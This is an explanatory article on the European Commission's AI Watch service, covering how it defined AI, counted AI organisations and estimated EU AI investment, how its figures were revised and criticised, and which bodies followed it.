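# AI Watch: the European Commission's AI monitoring service

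## What was AI Watch, and what replaced it?

AI Watch was a European Commission service that monitored the development, uptake and impact of artificial intelligence (AI) in Europe from 2018 to 2022. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, developed it with DG CONNECT, the Commission's digital policy department. According to the JRC's *AI Watch* page, last updated in May 2026, the service also covered the European Union's industrial, technological and research capacity in AI and the member states' AI policies. The JRC now describes AI Watch as the precursor to its Scientific AI Hub, which it launched in 2025.

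The Commission called AI Watch a "knowledge service". In practice, it was a research team that collected data and published reports, datasets and online dashboards for policymakers. Its reports carried the JRC's usual disclaimer that the scientific output did not imply a Commission policy position.

### Why the Commission wanted an observatory

In April 2018 the Commission published a European strategy on AI. The Commission wanted to raise the EU's technological capacity and its use of AI, prepare for social and economic change, and ensure a suitable ethical and legal framework. A declaration of cooperation on AI opened for signature the same month, and all the member states and Norway had signed it by December. Between June and November, officials from these countries and Switzerland met with the Commission to work out a joint programme. The result was the European Commission's *Coordinated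 Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), dated 7 December.

Much of the plan concerned investment in AI. The Commission cited estimates by the consultancy McKinsey that private investment in 2016 was €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. It wanted public and private investment in the EU to exceed €20 billion over 2018–2020, then rise gradually to €20 billion a year over the following decade. About €7 billion of that yearly sum would come from public budgets. The Commission's first contribution was €1.5 billion of research funding for 2018–2020, which it described as a 70% increase on 2014–2017.

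The plan also encouraged every member state to write a national AI strategy by mid-2019 that set out investment levels and measures for carrying it out. At the time, only France, Finland, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany had a dedicated strategy.

Such targets are of little use unless governments agree on what counts as an investment in AI and can compare countries. The European Commission therefore committed to agreeing on common indicators with the member states during 2019, "with the support of the AI Watch", to measure the uptake and development of AI and the success of the national strategies. The two sides also promised to identify relevant investment parameters that year, in a second commitment that the Joint Research Centre quotes in its data catalogue.

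The Joint Research Centre argued that existing data on industries and their research spending were inadequate for monitoring AI because they were often incomplete and not comparable across countries. The data also failed to capture AI activity spread over many scientific fields and economic sectors. For example, a car manufacturer that develops image recognition is easy to miss in figures organised by industry.

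### How the JRC built AI Watch

*AI Watch 2019 Activity Report* (Desruelle, Delipetrev and colleagues, 2020) credits DG CONNECT staff, particularly Juha Heikkilä and Cecile Huet, with first thinking of an observatory of AI developments in the EU in 2018. The JRC's Digital Economy Unit built the observatory, and work began in December 2018. Alessandro Annoni, who headed the unit at the time, played a key role in the launch.

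The JRC has since given slightly different accounts of what the Coordinated Plan did. Its *What is the role of science in the EU AI policy approach?* (2026) says the plan "set up" AI Watch, while in an earlier timeline the JRC wrote that the plan foresaw its creation. Neither account exactly matches the plan itself, which refers to AI Watch as something the JRC was already developing and gives its website address in a footnote. The plan seems to have given a public mandate to a project that the two departments had already started.

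In 2019 the Commission created a steering group of member state representatives, which met twice that year. According to Desruelle and colleagues, the group guided the development of AI Watch, created links with national administrations, and helped to collect and validate information, for instance on national AI strategies. National officials are well placed to correct errors about their own countries, but they also have an interest in how those countries appear, which matters for a service that promised an "independent assessment" of AI's effects. For its work on public services, the JRC also turned to the steering board of the EU's eGovernment Action Plan, another body of national representatives.

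The JRC divided AI Watch into these tasks:

- an overview of the AI "landscape" in Europe and worldwide, from research to market
- the evolution of AI technology
- the uptake of AI in selected sectors of the economy
- Europe's market shares in robotics
- the national AI initiatives of the member states
- the use and impact of AI in public services
- an index or dashboard of indicators for policymakers
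- an online portal for the results
- from 2020, the work of standards organisations on AI

Analyses of skills, data ecosystems, social questions and supporting technologies such as 5G were to follow. This was a wide remit for a team from one unit, and the team spent most of the first year designing methods. It first needed a definition of AI that it could use for measurement. Most of the publications from the 2019 work came out in early 2020.

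In 2019 the JRC approached several organisations that were already observing AI. The most productive contact was with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that was preparing its own AI Policy Observatory. Together they collected information on national AI strategies in the EU and published it on both websites in February 2020. The JRC also held talks with the German Observatory for AI, which the federal labour ministry officially launched in March 2020, and with the AI Observatory of the Politecnico di Milano, whose management school had already carried out two national surveys of AI uptake in Italy. It also contacted the AI laboratory of the Jozef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. Desruelle and colleagues call these exchanges "preliminary dialogues" and report no joint results apart from the OECD work.

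The JRC had a firmer arrangement with the Italian region of Lombardy, which signed a collaboration agreement to support AI Watch. The plan was to recruit a panel of employers, researchers, public bodies and workers and track how AI affected them over time. The JRC's reason was that national totals often hide very different regional and local conditions.

### The 2018 report and the HUMAINT project

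Some of the JRC's best-known early work on AI was not part of AI Watch. On 4 December 2018, three days before the date of the Coordinated Plan, the JRC launched *Artificial Intelligence: A European Perspective* (2018), a long report by twenty authors, edited by Massimo Craglia. The report presents the United States, China and Europe as the three leaders in AI. It argues that Europe should worry less about winning a race than about finding a human-centred, ethical and secure way to use the technology, and that Europe could do so by building on its research, its legal standards and the local sharing of data. The Joint Research Centre's *Launch of Flagship report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summed up this position as "AI for society", a path between "AI for profit" and "AI for control".

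The report helps to explain why an observatory seemed necessary. It found neither theory nor evidence very conclusive about jobs, and no empirical evidence that favoured one scenario for economic growth over another. It called for close monitoring of AI's effects on the economy in the coming years. Five of the thirteen people who wrote the AI Watch activity report, including Craglia, had also worked on the 2018 report.

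HUMAINT, a Joint Research Centre (JRC) project on how AI affects human behaviour, began in the same year. The JRC says the project started in its Centre for Advanced Studies. Emilia Gómez led a small team that combined machine learning, economics and cognitive science. Desruelle and colleagues describe HUMAINT as closely related to AI Watch and give it a chapter of their report, but it had its own aims and staff.

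The team compared human and algorithmic assessments of the risk that defendants in Catalonia would reoffend, and examined the trade-off between accurate prediction and equal treatment of different groups. It also studied how social robots affect children's development and how AI influences music and culture.

The fourth setting, the labour market, shows how the two projects fitted together. HUMAINT researchers broke occupations down into tasks and identified the cognitive abilities each task requires. They then linked those abilities to areas of AI research, and used the amount of research activity in each area as a rough guide to future progress. For this last step they relied on a collection of AI test results that AI Watch had assembled. The method shows which abilities within an occupation AI is most likely to affect, whereas a simpler estimate would give only the share of jobs at risk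 of automation.

### How AI Watch ended

AI Watch's publications in 2022, its last year, included a survey of AI in Europe's public sector and a new edition of its review of national strategies. Its dashboards remain online, but the Joint Research Centre warns that nobody has updated their data since 2020. They therefore show Europe as it was before generative AI, which produces text and images, reached the general public.

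Neither the Joint Research Centre (JRC) nor the wider Commission appears to have published a reason for ending AI Watch. The closest the JRC has come is to say that its AI research has "broadened in scope" since the project began. This is consistent with its own history of the period, in which the JRC describes 2018–2020 as an exploratory phase, when it worked to understand AI and its implications, and 2021–2023 as a phase when policy turned to writing legal requirements. In the second phase, its scientists were advising on the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. A general observatory may have lost priority as this work grew, but the JRC has not said so.

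The Joint Research Centre (JRC) kept using the AI Watch name for several years after the project ended. In November 2025 it was still publishing under the AI Watch heading, and its *AI uptake* page from that month describes its current work on the spread of AI across sectors as building on the "proven methodologies" of AI Watch. In spring 2026 the JRC was still using its *AI Watch* portal as a general hub for its AI research. Its separate *AI Watch* website carried new JRC publications in May 2026, including a study of job advertisements and training courses. Despite its title, the JRC's *About AI Watch* page from June 2026 describes the Scientific AI Hub.

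Anything the JRC produced after 2022 is part of its wider research rather than AI Watch, even if it appears on an AI Watch site or uses methods the AI Watch team developed.

### What came afterwards

No single body took over everything that AI Watch did. The first new institution was the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT), which the JRC inaugurated in Seville on 18 April 2023, as the European Commission's *DSA enforcement* (2023) announced. ECAT belongs to the JRC and works closely with DG CONNECT, which had produced AI Watch together. Unlike AI Watch, ECAT supports the enforcement of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services that entered into force in November 2022. The law requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess and act on the systemic risks that arise from their services, including from the algorithms that rank, recommend and moderate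 content.

According to the *About ECAT* page, staff at the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) inspect algorithmic systems, run technical tests to learn how they work, and advise on procedures that give regulators and researchers access to platforms' data. They also study the longer-term effects of algorithms on society, with a focus on recommender systems. AI Watch described whole countries and sectors, whereas ECAT examines particular companies' systems to support a regulator that can act on the findings. The two overlap in staff departments and subject matter, but ECAT did not inherit AI Watch's monitoring tasks.

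The Scientific AI Hub followed in 2025. It brings together research, tools and event news from several Joint Research Centre (JRC) teams, covering AI's use in science, healthcare and public administration, its risks and opportunities, and its trustworthy adoption. The Hub also supports the European Strategy for AI in Science, a 2025 Commission programme that helps scientists adopt AI in their research. According to the JRC, it does this by continually monitoring and evaluating AI models and systems for strategic scientific research. The March 2026 version of the JRC's *About AI Watch* page omits this work, so the public description of the Hub was still changing a year after its launch.

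Testing how well AI models serve scientists is different work from counting a country's AI companies or estimating its investment. The current description of the Joint Research Centre's *Scientific AI Hub* mentions tracking the development and deployment of AI, but not national strategies or investment, which were central to AI Watch.

The Commission has given much of that work to another body. In October 2025, the Commission announced an AI Observatory in its Apply AI Strategy, a programme to increase the use of AI in industry and government. The Observatory would develop performance indicators and monitor AI developments, impact and future trends, which is close to the idea DG CONNECT staff had in 2018. According to the Western Balkans Info Hub's *European Commission has Launched the Apply Artificial Intelligence Alliance*, the Observatory will begin by tracking public and private investment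 in AI, using a method developed with the OECD.

The law firm Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025) gives the second quarter of 2026 as the Observatory's planned starting date. In May 2026 the European Commission still referred to the Observatory in the future tense. By November the Commission described it as "a new initiative" to monitor and boost the uptake of AI in key sectors, four years after the Commission's previous AI observatory had closed.

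## How did AI Watch define AI and track its makers and abilities?

AI Watch needed a definition of AI before it could count AI companies or compare countries, because governments, researchers and businesses used the term differently. In February 2020 the team published an operational definition, meaning one made for measuring. It consists of a taxonomy of AI fields and a list of keywords that researchers can search for in patents, papers and company descriptions.

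### The operational definition

Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues (2020), in *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence*, compared 55 documents from 1955 to 2019: 29 policy and institutional reports, 23 research publications and 3 market reports. Many of the definitions referred to human intelligence, which is itself hard to define or measure. The team concluded that most were vague and described an ideal rather than something a researcher could measure. Even so, four features kept recurring:

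- perceiving an environment, including the complexity of the real world
- processing information, by collecting and interpreting data
- making decisions, which includes reasoning, learning and acting with some autonomy
- achieving specific goals

The team started from the definition of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, civil society and industry whom the Commission had appointed to support its AI strategy. The Expert Group defined AI systems as software, and possibly hardware, that people design to pursue a complex goal. Such a system gathers, interprets and reasons about data from its environment, then decides on the best action. It can follow symbolic rules or learn a numerical model, and it can adapt by analysing the effects of its earlier actions. Samoili and colleagues preferred this definition because it covered all four features. They admitted it was highly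 technical and suggested simpler wordings for other uses, such as business surveys.

The team divided AI into eight domains and gave each a set of search terms, because nobody can search a patent database for systems that decide on the best action. It called five domains "core", because they correspond to AI's fundamental aims, and three "transversal", because they cut across the others.

| Type | Domain | Subdomains |
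|---|---|---|
| Core | Reasoning | Knowledge representation, automated reasoning, common sense reasoning |
| Core | Planning | Planning and scheduling, searching, optimisation |
| Core | Learning | Machine learning |
| Core | Communication | Natural language processing |
| Core | Perception | Computer vision, analysis of speech and other sound |
| Transversal | Integration and interaction | Robotics and automation, self-driving and connected vehicles, systems made up of several interacting agents |
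| Transversal | Services | AI services, such as ready-made software in the cloud |
| Transversal | Ethics and philosophy | AI ethics, philosophy of AI |

The Expert Group had described AI as an academic discipline. The team added services and ethics because AI Watch also had to monitor businesses and AI's effects on society. The domains overlap. For example, "gradient descent" is a planning keyword, although engineers use it mainly to train neural networks, which belong to the learning domain.

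The team chose the keywords in several steps. It took research articles from 2005, 2009 and 2017 that mentioned "artificial intelligence" in their title, abstract or keywords, and identified the 137 specialised journals that had published them. In those three years the journals published 25,600 articles with 57,850 different keywords. The researchers kept the most frequent keywords, removed generic terms and added common phrases from companies' descriptions of their business. To find important terms without the bias of an expert's judgement, they also ran a topic model, which statistically groups documents by the words they tend to share, on about 64,000 research and business records. Experts in several fields of AI then reviewed the result. The automatic steps had captured knowledge representation and AI ethics poorly, so the team added terms for both.

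Some keywords are safe to search for alone, such as "deep learning" or "face recognition". Others, such as "classification", "accountability" and "industrial robot", often appear in texts that have nothing to do with AI, so the team counted them only where they appeared with one of the safe terms.

The list reflects its time, with terms for learning and language that include "generative model" and "chatbot" but neither "transformer" nor "large language model". The team expected to update the list as the technology changed, and the second edition, the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch. Defining Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, followed in October 2021. By then the Commission had proposed the AI Act, and the new edition took into account the proposal's legal definition of AI. The team still wanted its own operational definition to decide what to count as AI. It extended the literature review to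 2021 and briefly described other ways to classify AI: by family of algorithms, by the cognitive ability a system reproduces, by function, or by the economic sector that uses it.

### How a keyword becomes a country's figure

The JRC maps a technology by finding the organisations active in it, a method called techno-economic segment analysis. It had already tried the method on photonics, the technology of light. The organisations found, called "players", are companies, universities, research institutes and public bodies. In *The AI techno-economic complex System*, Righi, Samoili and colleagues (2020) applied the method to AI for 2009–2018. They used some AI-only databases and searched general ones for 15 terms, including "machine learning", "neural network", "robotics" and "chatbot".

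Suppose that Hallmeier, an invented maker of harvesters in Linz, Austria, applied for a patent in 2015 on a camera that uses a neural network to recognise weeds. It would enter the figures like this:

1. The researchers search a patent database and find "neural network" in the summary of Hallmeier's application. The application becomes one AI "activity".
2. They look up where the applicant is. If they cannot find any location, they drop it.
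3. They check whether Hallmeier already appears in Linz under a slightly different name, and merge the duplicates. A Hallmeier laboratory in Munich would remain a separate player and add one to Germany's total.
4. They record Hallmeier as a firm, rather than a research institute or a government body.
5. A topic model estimates from the wording which branch of AI the patent belongs to, in this case probably image recognition.
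6. Hallmeier adds one player and one activity to the totals for Austria and the EU.

A second patent would add another activity, but Hallmeier would still count as one player, the same as a single-office company a thousand times its size. If it had bought the camera from a supplier, it would not appear at all, because its business description is about harvesters. Righi and colleagues give carmakers as a real example of companies that the method finds only through patents or research papers.

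The researchers initially found 35,276 players. In cleaning the data, they dropped 11% for lack of a location and removed about 2,300 duplicates, which left 29,094. They could not determine the organisation type of 3,312 of these and assumed they were firms, so about one in eight of the firms in the study was classified by assumption.

### The landscape and the AI Watch Index

AI Watch's first landscape report, which also covered 2009–2018, gave a higher total of 34,000 players from nearly 58,000 documents. Differences in data cleaning may explain part of the gap. In the journal version by Righi and colleagues, the United States had 30.0% of players, China 25.5% and the EU, which then included the United Kingdom, 18.7%. The EU's share of research institutes was higher, at 20.5%. Canada and South Korea had the most players relative to the size of their economies.

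The Commission had also promised an AI index in its 2018 strategy, according to a Joint Research Centre (JRC) presentation. At first the JRC intended to explore whether it could merge indicators into one or more composite scores. Lopez Cobo, Righi and colleagues (2021) then selected indicators that would, as far as possible, allow comparison between countries and over time. Despite its name, *AI Watch Index 2021* (Righi, Pineda León and colleagues, 2022) is a collection of 22 separate indicators and does not rank countries by an overall score. This was probably wise, because a single score would have required the JRC to decide how many patents are worth one research paper, and China's ranking in particular would have depended on the answer.

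The indicators fall into five dimensions: the global landscape, industry, research and development, technology, and societal aspects. The figures for players now covered 2009–2020 and an EU without the United Kingdom. The table combines them with data on activities from the Joint Research Centre's *EU in the global Artificial Intelligence landscape*, a 2021 policy brief by the same team.

| | United States | China | EU |
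|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 13,770 | 11,362 | 5,933 |
| Players per €1 billion of GDP | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Activities per player | 1.84 | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Firms with both a core business in AI and AI patents | 233 | 226 | 43 |

The ranking depends on the unit counted. The United States has the most players, but China has the most activities, with roughly 73,000 against 25,000 for the United States and 8,000 for the EU, calculated by multiplying players by activities per player. China's activities are mostly patent applications. The Index warns that government subsidies and lower quality standards had inflated the number of Chinese patents, but it still describes China as a primary player.

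The EU scored highest in AI services and autonomous robotics. The Index measures specialisation by "revealed comparative advantage": the share of a country's AI activities in a given field, divided by the world's share in that field. Autonomous robotics made up 7.4% of the EU's AI activities and 2.1% of the world's, a ratio of about 3.5. The ratio for AI services was 2.7. These ratios show how a country's activities are divided among fields, not how good or numerous they are. China's huge output of patents in other fields also lowers the world share of services and robotics, which makes any region with few patents look more specialised in them.

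The EU came second to the United States in papers at leading AI conferences, with about the same number of players, but did much worse in patents. The societal indicators showed that researchers at AI conferences were becoming more diverse by gender, location and type of employer. They also showed more AI content in master's degrees than in bachelor's degrees. The Joint Research Centre also found European countries active in standard-setting. According to its *AI Watch Index* (2022) announcement, 18 of the 33 participating members of the main international committee on AI standards were European national bodies.

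Brexit had a large effect on the EU's figures, but the Index (Righi et al.) overstates it when it says that the United Kingdom accounted for more than half of the players in the 28-member EU. The JRC's own counts are 3,178 players in the UK and about 5,930 in the other 27 countries, which makes the British share about 35%.

The choice of sources affects the EU's measured size even more. The JRC left EU-funded research projects out of its international comparisons because organisations in most other countries cannot join them. When it included them, the EU gained another 5,402 players and its total almost doubled. Only 8% of the organisations in these projects appeared elsewhere in the data. Either the standard method misses thousands of organisations that work on AI, or many participants in EU projects do little AI work outside them. The JRC thought that many of these firms used AI in their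 work but not as their main business.

### Counting generative AI

The Joint Research Centre has continued this kind of counting since AI Watch ended, including in its *Generative AI Outlook Report* (2025). The European Commission's summary of the report, *How is generative AI impacting our economy, society and policy?*, attributes 60% of the world's generative AI activities to China, 12% to the United States and 7% to the EU. These activities include research, patents, business operations and investment. The EU produces 21% of research papers on generative AI, the second-largest share in the world, but only 2% of patent applications.

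These percentages are weak evidence of who has the best or most widely used systems. *Generative AI and foundation models in the EU*, a study for the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, examined companies and investment along the generative AI supply chain and found significant US dominance. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025), a news article on an annual report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, likewise describes US dominance in private investment and AI supercomputing. A country can have 12% of activities and still lead the industry if a few of its companies spend far more than everyone else. A minor patent and a leading AI model may each count as one activity, and changing the keywords can't correct for that.

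Activity counts are more useful for seeing where a region's research fails to become business. The EU has 21% of papers but 2% of patents, and European start-ups struggle to raise venture capital. Both facts suggest such a gap. Patents are still an imperfect measure, because companies often cannot patent software and Chinese policy has encouraged patenting.

The rest of the Outlook Report is about effects and policy. The JRC expects considerable productivity gains, especially in highly skilled professions, and sees promise in earlier disease diagnosis, teaching materials tailored to each pupil and more autonomous factories. It also warns that children are more vulnerable to manipulation and false information. In a JRC experiment with AI models for financial decisions, the results favoured men by about 4%. The European Commission lists the main responses: audits and regular monitoring of AI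 systems, more diverse datasets and developers, investment in innovation, and education in critical thinking and media literacy.

### Tracking what AI can do

AI Watch also tried to track the abilities of AI systems directly. Its simplest product was an online timeline of selected breakthroughs since the 1950s. The most ambitious was the AIcollaboratory, a database of results from benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). Fernando Martínez-Plumed, José Hernández-Orallo and Emilia Gómez developed the method, according to the Joint Research Centre record of their 2020 report.

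Each entry in the AIcollaboratory recorded which system was tested, on what task and how. In Desruelle and colleagues' image classification example, a user could compare systems on several collections of images, such as MNIST's handwritten digits, or choose one collection and see how the best score rose over time. Outside researchers could add results. The designers' larger aim was to combine many tests to draw broader conclusions about systems' abilities, since a high score on MNIST shows that a system can read digits but not that it can recognise objects in general.

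In the Index, Righi and colleagues reported better performance between 2016 and 2021 on every task they examined. Speech had the highest scores. Video analysis and reasoning about language started low and improved fastest. Rising scores are good evidence of progress on particular tests, but developers also tune their systems to popular tests. JRC researchers discussed such weaknesses again in a 2025 review of benchmarks.

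Benchmark results are also a poor way to judge whether a technology is ready for use. In 2020 Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo assessed this for AI Watch using technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a technology proven in real use). They rated several kinds of AI, including machine translation, self-driving cars and virtual assistants, and divided each into layers of increasing generality. For example, an assistant that can help with almost any request belongs to a higher layer than one that carries out a fixed set of spoken commands. They found that narrow systems could reach the top of the readiness scale but general ones were still far from it.

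This pattern did not last for software. In 2026 people routinely use a single AI model to translate, write, program and answer questions on most subjects, and companies sell such models as finished products. The study remains a useful record of how far away general assistants seemed in 2020. Its distinction between readiness and generality still makes sense, since a widely available product can be unreliable at some of the tasks people give it.

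In 2021, Martínez-Plumed and three colleagues took around 2,000 results from 25 popular machine learning benchmarks and traced the links between the researchers and institutions that had submitted them. Communities that kept working on a benchmark, and that combined several institutions or both companies and universities, were more likely to set a new record. The finding applies only to the benchmarks they chose.

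HUMAINT's labour-market study, which Songül Tolan and colleagues published in full in 2021, was also based on benchmarks. They linked 59 work tasks, taken from worker surveys and an occupations database, to 328 benchmarks through 14 cognitive abilities. Using abilities as the link allowed them to assess tasks for which nobody had yet built an AI system. For example, research on language comprehension is relevant to a task that requires it, even if no benchmark resembles the task.

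They found that AI could affect some occupations that earlier waves of automation had largely spared. Highly skilled workers, including doctors and teachers, were among the most exposed. The European Commission cites a JRC finding that teachers were more exposed to AI than 90% of other occupations. A job counts as exposed when AI research is active in the abilities it requires, so the same score could describe a teacher who loses work to AI or one who uses it to prepare lessons. Research activity is also an indirect measure of progress, because a field can attract many researchers when its problems are proving hard to solve.

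## What did AI Watch find on investment, national policy and public services, and how reliable was it?

AI Watch's most politically important figure was its estimate of how much the EU invests in AI, because the Commission and the member states had set a target of €20 billion a year. Companies seldom separate AI from other software and research in their accounts, so the JRC had to estimate investment with a model.

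### How the investment model works

Nepelski and Sobolewski (2020), in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*, treated AI as a general-purpose technology, which means that its value, like that of electricity, lies mainly in its use across the whole economy. On this view, a bank that buys a fraud-detection system gains little unless it also trains its staff and reorganises their work. The model therefore covers ten kinds of spending:

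- the pay of information and communication technology (ICT) specialists and university teachers, and corporate training
- research and development (R&D)
- computer hardware, software and databases, and telecommunications equipment
- product design, brand and "organisational capital", which is a company's knowledge of how to run itself

This is a broader meaning of investment than the usual one. Business statistics treat staff training, for example, as an ordinary expense.

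Nepelski and Sobolewski first added up everything the 28 member states spent on these items in 2018, whether or not it had anything to do with AI, and got about €1.95 trillion. They then multiplied the spending on each item by an estimated AI share. For hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, they used AI's share of the world's ICT patents, which was about 0.63%. The EU spent about €387 billion on these products, which gives €2.4 billion of AI investment. For R&D they used AI's share of each country's own patents, and for teachers' pay the share of university programmes devoted to AI.

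Using the patent shares assumes that buyers spend on AI in the same proportion as suppliers offer it, and that suppliers offer it in the same proportion as inventors patent it. Nepelski and Sobolewski admitted that both assumptions were "quite strong". If companies rush to buy AI because of hype, for instance, AI's share of their spending will exceed its share of patents.

AI Watch's published ranges are also easy to misread. The lower figure uses patents filed since 2000, and the higher one uses patents filed since 2010, when AI was more common. The gap between them shows the effect of that one choice, not a margin of error, and Nepelski and Sobolewski acknowledged that they had no measure of the estimates' precision. The estimates also relied on two databases on intangible assets that ended in 2015 and lacked seven and nine member states respectively, so the researchers filled the gaps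 with figures from countries with similar spending patterns.

### The estimates and their revision

AI Watch published three investment reports. The last column of this table shows what the third report implies about the earlier years.

| Year | Estimate when first published | Share of the €20 billion target | Estimate implied by the 2022 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €7.0–8.4 billion (28 countries) | 35–42% | €7.4–8.2 billion (27 countries) |
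| 2019 | €7.9–9.0 billion (27 countries) | 40–45% | €10.6–12.5 billion |
| 2020 | €12.7–16.0 billion (27 countries) | 64–80% | the same |

The Joint Research Centre estimated that AI investment grew by 39% in 2019, although its total for that year looks only slightly higher than its total for 2018. The totals look close because the first report included the United Kingdom, which the second left out.

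The 2022 report from the Joint Research Centre (JRC) also implies a higher figure for 2019. The JRC wrote that investment had grown by €2.1–3.5 billion in 2020. Subtracting this from the 2020 estimate gives €10.6–12.5 billion for 2019, about a third more than the JRC had published a year earlier. According to an annex, the main reason is that the JRC changed how it estimated AI's share of R&D. It had previously used patents alone, but now it averaged the results from patents and scientific publications, because many AI technologies cannot be patented. R&D made up about €0.9 billion of the 2019 total under the old method, but the new report implies about €3.9 billion, and this increase accounts for most of the revision.

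The new method is probably better, but the revision shows how much the total depends on a single choice of indicator.

Patents also explain much of the growth between the first and third reports. The estimate for hardware, software and telecommunications equipment rose from €2.4 billion in 2018 to €4.6 billion in 2020, while AI's share of ICT patents rose from 0.63% to 1.31%. Dividing €4.6 billion by the new share gives about €350 billion of underlying spending, less than in 2018, when the total still included the United Kingdom. The estimate therefore rose mainly because the JRC counted more AI patents, all from 2018 or earlier.

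The JRC's forecasts need similar care. In 2021 it predicted that investment would reach €22.4 billion by 2025 if the EU maintained "a similar level of growth". Growth of 39% a year would have produced €57–65 billion. The forecast fits only if investment rose each year by the same amount in euros as in 2019, which gives €21–24 billion. A year later the JRC expected more than €30 billion by 2025.

At least one country's figure, Ireland's, is clearly distorted. France and Germany each invested over €3 billion in 2020, and Ireland came third with just over €2 billion, ahead of Spain and Italy. Ireland's estimate had grown by 208% in 2019. The JRC linked such jumps to multinationals that move sales proceeds or assets to their Irish subsidiaries. The model can't separate these transfers from real spending on AI in Ireland.

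### The Court of Auditors' criticism

In 2024 the European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's finances, concluded that the Commission's monitoring of AI investment "was not systematic". The auditors found that the Commission had no proper system for checking how AI investments performed and had not specified how much each member state should contribute to the investment target. They also called the targets vague, and outdated because they had not changed since 2018.

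The auditors nevertheless seem to have relied on AI Watch for one of their main findings. They wrote that, "according to estimates", the investment gap between the United States and the EU had more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, to over €10 billion. They did not name the source in their announcement, but the JRC's 2022 report estimates investment in 2020 at €21.2 billion in the United States and €10.7 billion in the EU, a gap of €10.5 billion. Its growth rates imply a gap of about €4.4 billion in 2018, so its figures match the auditors' finding closely enough that coincidence is unlikely.

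The JRC left the pay of AI specialists and university teachers out of this comparison because it had no comparable American data. That pay made up 36% of its total for the EU, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

In its reply, the European Commission said that AI Watch had monitored the Coordinated Plan from the beginning, "in particular" the adoption of national strategies. It added that in 2023 it had started developing a new monitoring framework with the OECD, covering national strategies, investment and the uptake of AI. The Commission also defended its spending, saying it had provided more than €3 billion for AI research and development in 2021–2022, above its plan of €1 billion a year. However, Science|Business' *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (2024) reports that the auditors found the EU had underspent on AI by €600 million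 because its research programme started late in 2021.

The auditors' criticism of the monitoring seems fair, even though AI Watch had published estimates three years in a row. If a government promised €500 million for AI and spent half of it, AI Watch's model could not show the shortfall, because the programme would affect the estimates only through changes in total spending, patents, publications or university courses. Checking such promises requires counting actual projects and payments. The consultancy Eticas attempted this for EU funds and found about €10 billion for AI projects between 2014 and 2020.

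### The OECD's new estimate

The new framework in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025) keeps AI Watch's assumptions about AI as a general-purpose technology, its ten items and its two steps. But the paper estimates that the EU invested €257 billion in AI in 2023, within a range of €220–294 billion, which is about 16 times AI Watch's highest estimate for 2020. The private sector accounted for 73% of the 2023 investment.

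Most of the difference comes from the method, although investment also grew quickly in those years. Fonteneau and colleagues give growth rates since 2019 for six of the items, including software and R&D. Working backwards from these rates gives about €77 billion for the six items in 2019, while AI Watch's revised figure for all ten items that year was at most €12.5 billion.

The AI shares changed far more than the list of items did:

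| Type of spending | Average AI share, JRC (2022) | Average AI share, OECD (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, software and telecommunications equipment | 1.31% | 27.9% |
| ICT specialists' pay | 1.05% | 15.6% |
| Training, design, brand and organisational capital | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| University teachers' pay | 2.7% | 0.4% |

For equipment, AI Watch had used one worldwide patent share for every country, while the OECD used each country's own share and more recent patents. The OECD's method produces some strange results. Lithuania's AI patents come to 133% of its ICT patents, which is possible because the OECD defines the two groups separately. The model's estimate of Lithuania's AI spending on equipment is therefore higher than the country's total spending on digital equipment. Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no AI patents in the data, so their estimated AI spending on software is zero.

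The largest item, at €101 billion, is the pay of ICT specialists who work on AI. No country publishes a count of these people. AI Watch had estimated their number from recent graduates of AI programmes. Fonteneau and colleagues instead used the number of university places on programmes with AI content, which they took from Righi and colleagues' AI Watch Index. A student on a course that includes some AI may never work in the field. By this measure, 57% of Romania's ICT specialists work on AI, although the country supposedly spends nothing on AI software.

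When Fonteneau and colleagues tested a different set of shares, the EU total fell by only 6%, but France's estimate dropped from €44 billion to €37 billion and Romania's rose from €3.8 billion to €6.7 billion. They warn that the absolute amounts can vary considerably with the shares, although they consider the ranking of countries fairly stable. The estimates for equipment and intangible assets fell in 2023, largely because AI's share of patents declined, but European companies are unlikely to have cut their spending on AI in the first full year after ChatGPT's release.

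The new estimate makes the old target almost meaningless. The OECD's review of the Coordinated Plan still gives the target as at least €20 billion a year by 2030, which the EU passed long ago by the new method. In February 2025 the EU announced a further target, to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, which Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) cites as a sign of a shift towards industrial policy. The €200 billion is less than the OECD estimates the EU invested in 2023 alone. The targets and the estimate define investment differently, so the estimate is a poor check on whether the targets have been met.

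The method is more useful for comparing countries at one point in time. According to the OECD's *Measuring AI investment* page, the United States invested about €90 billion in AI research and development in 2023, compared with €33 billion in the EU. The OECD calls the method "experimental" and plans estimates for 2024 and 2025. Firmer numbers should come from the new international rules for national accounts, which list AI as an asset for the first time. Fonteneau and colleagues expect the first national estimates under these rules by 2029–2030.

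### Was AI Watch independent?

AI Watch promised an "independent assessment", and its investment reports are the hardest to reconcile with that promise. The first report had two authors, both from the JRC. Three of the 2022 report's six authors worked for DG CONNECT, which was responsible for the policy.

This arrangement is worrying because DG CONNECT had an interest in showing progress towards the €20 billion target, and its officials helped to write the report that measured this progress. A change of method in that report raised the 2019 estimate from at most 45% of the target to as much as 63%. The annex explains the change, but the executive summary does not mention it.

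However, the JRC listed the officials as authors, published its method and gave a sound scientific reason for the revision. The OECD later adopted the same combination of patents and publications for R&D. The report also contains findings that were awkward for the Commission. It found that the United States invested about twice as much as the EU in the categories it could compare, and that EU growth suffered more during the pandemic than growth in the United States or the United Kingdom. Policy officials may also have made the work more useful, since they knew which figures governments needed.

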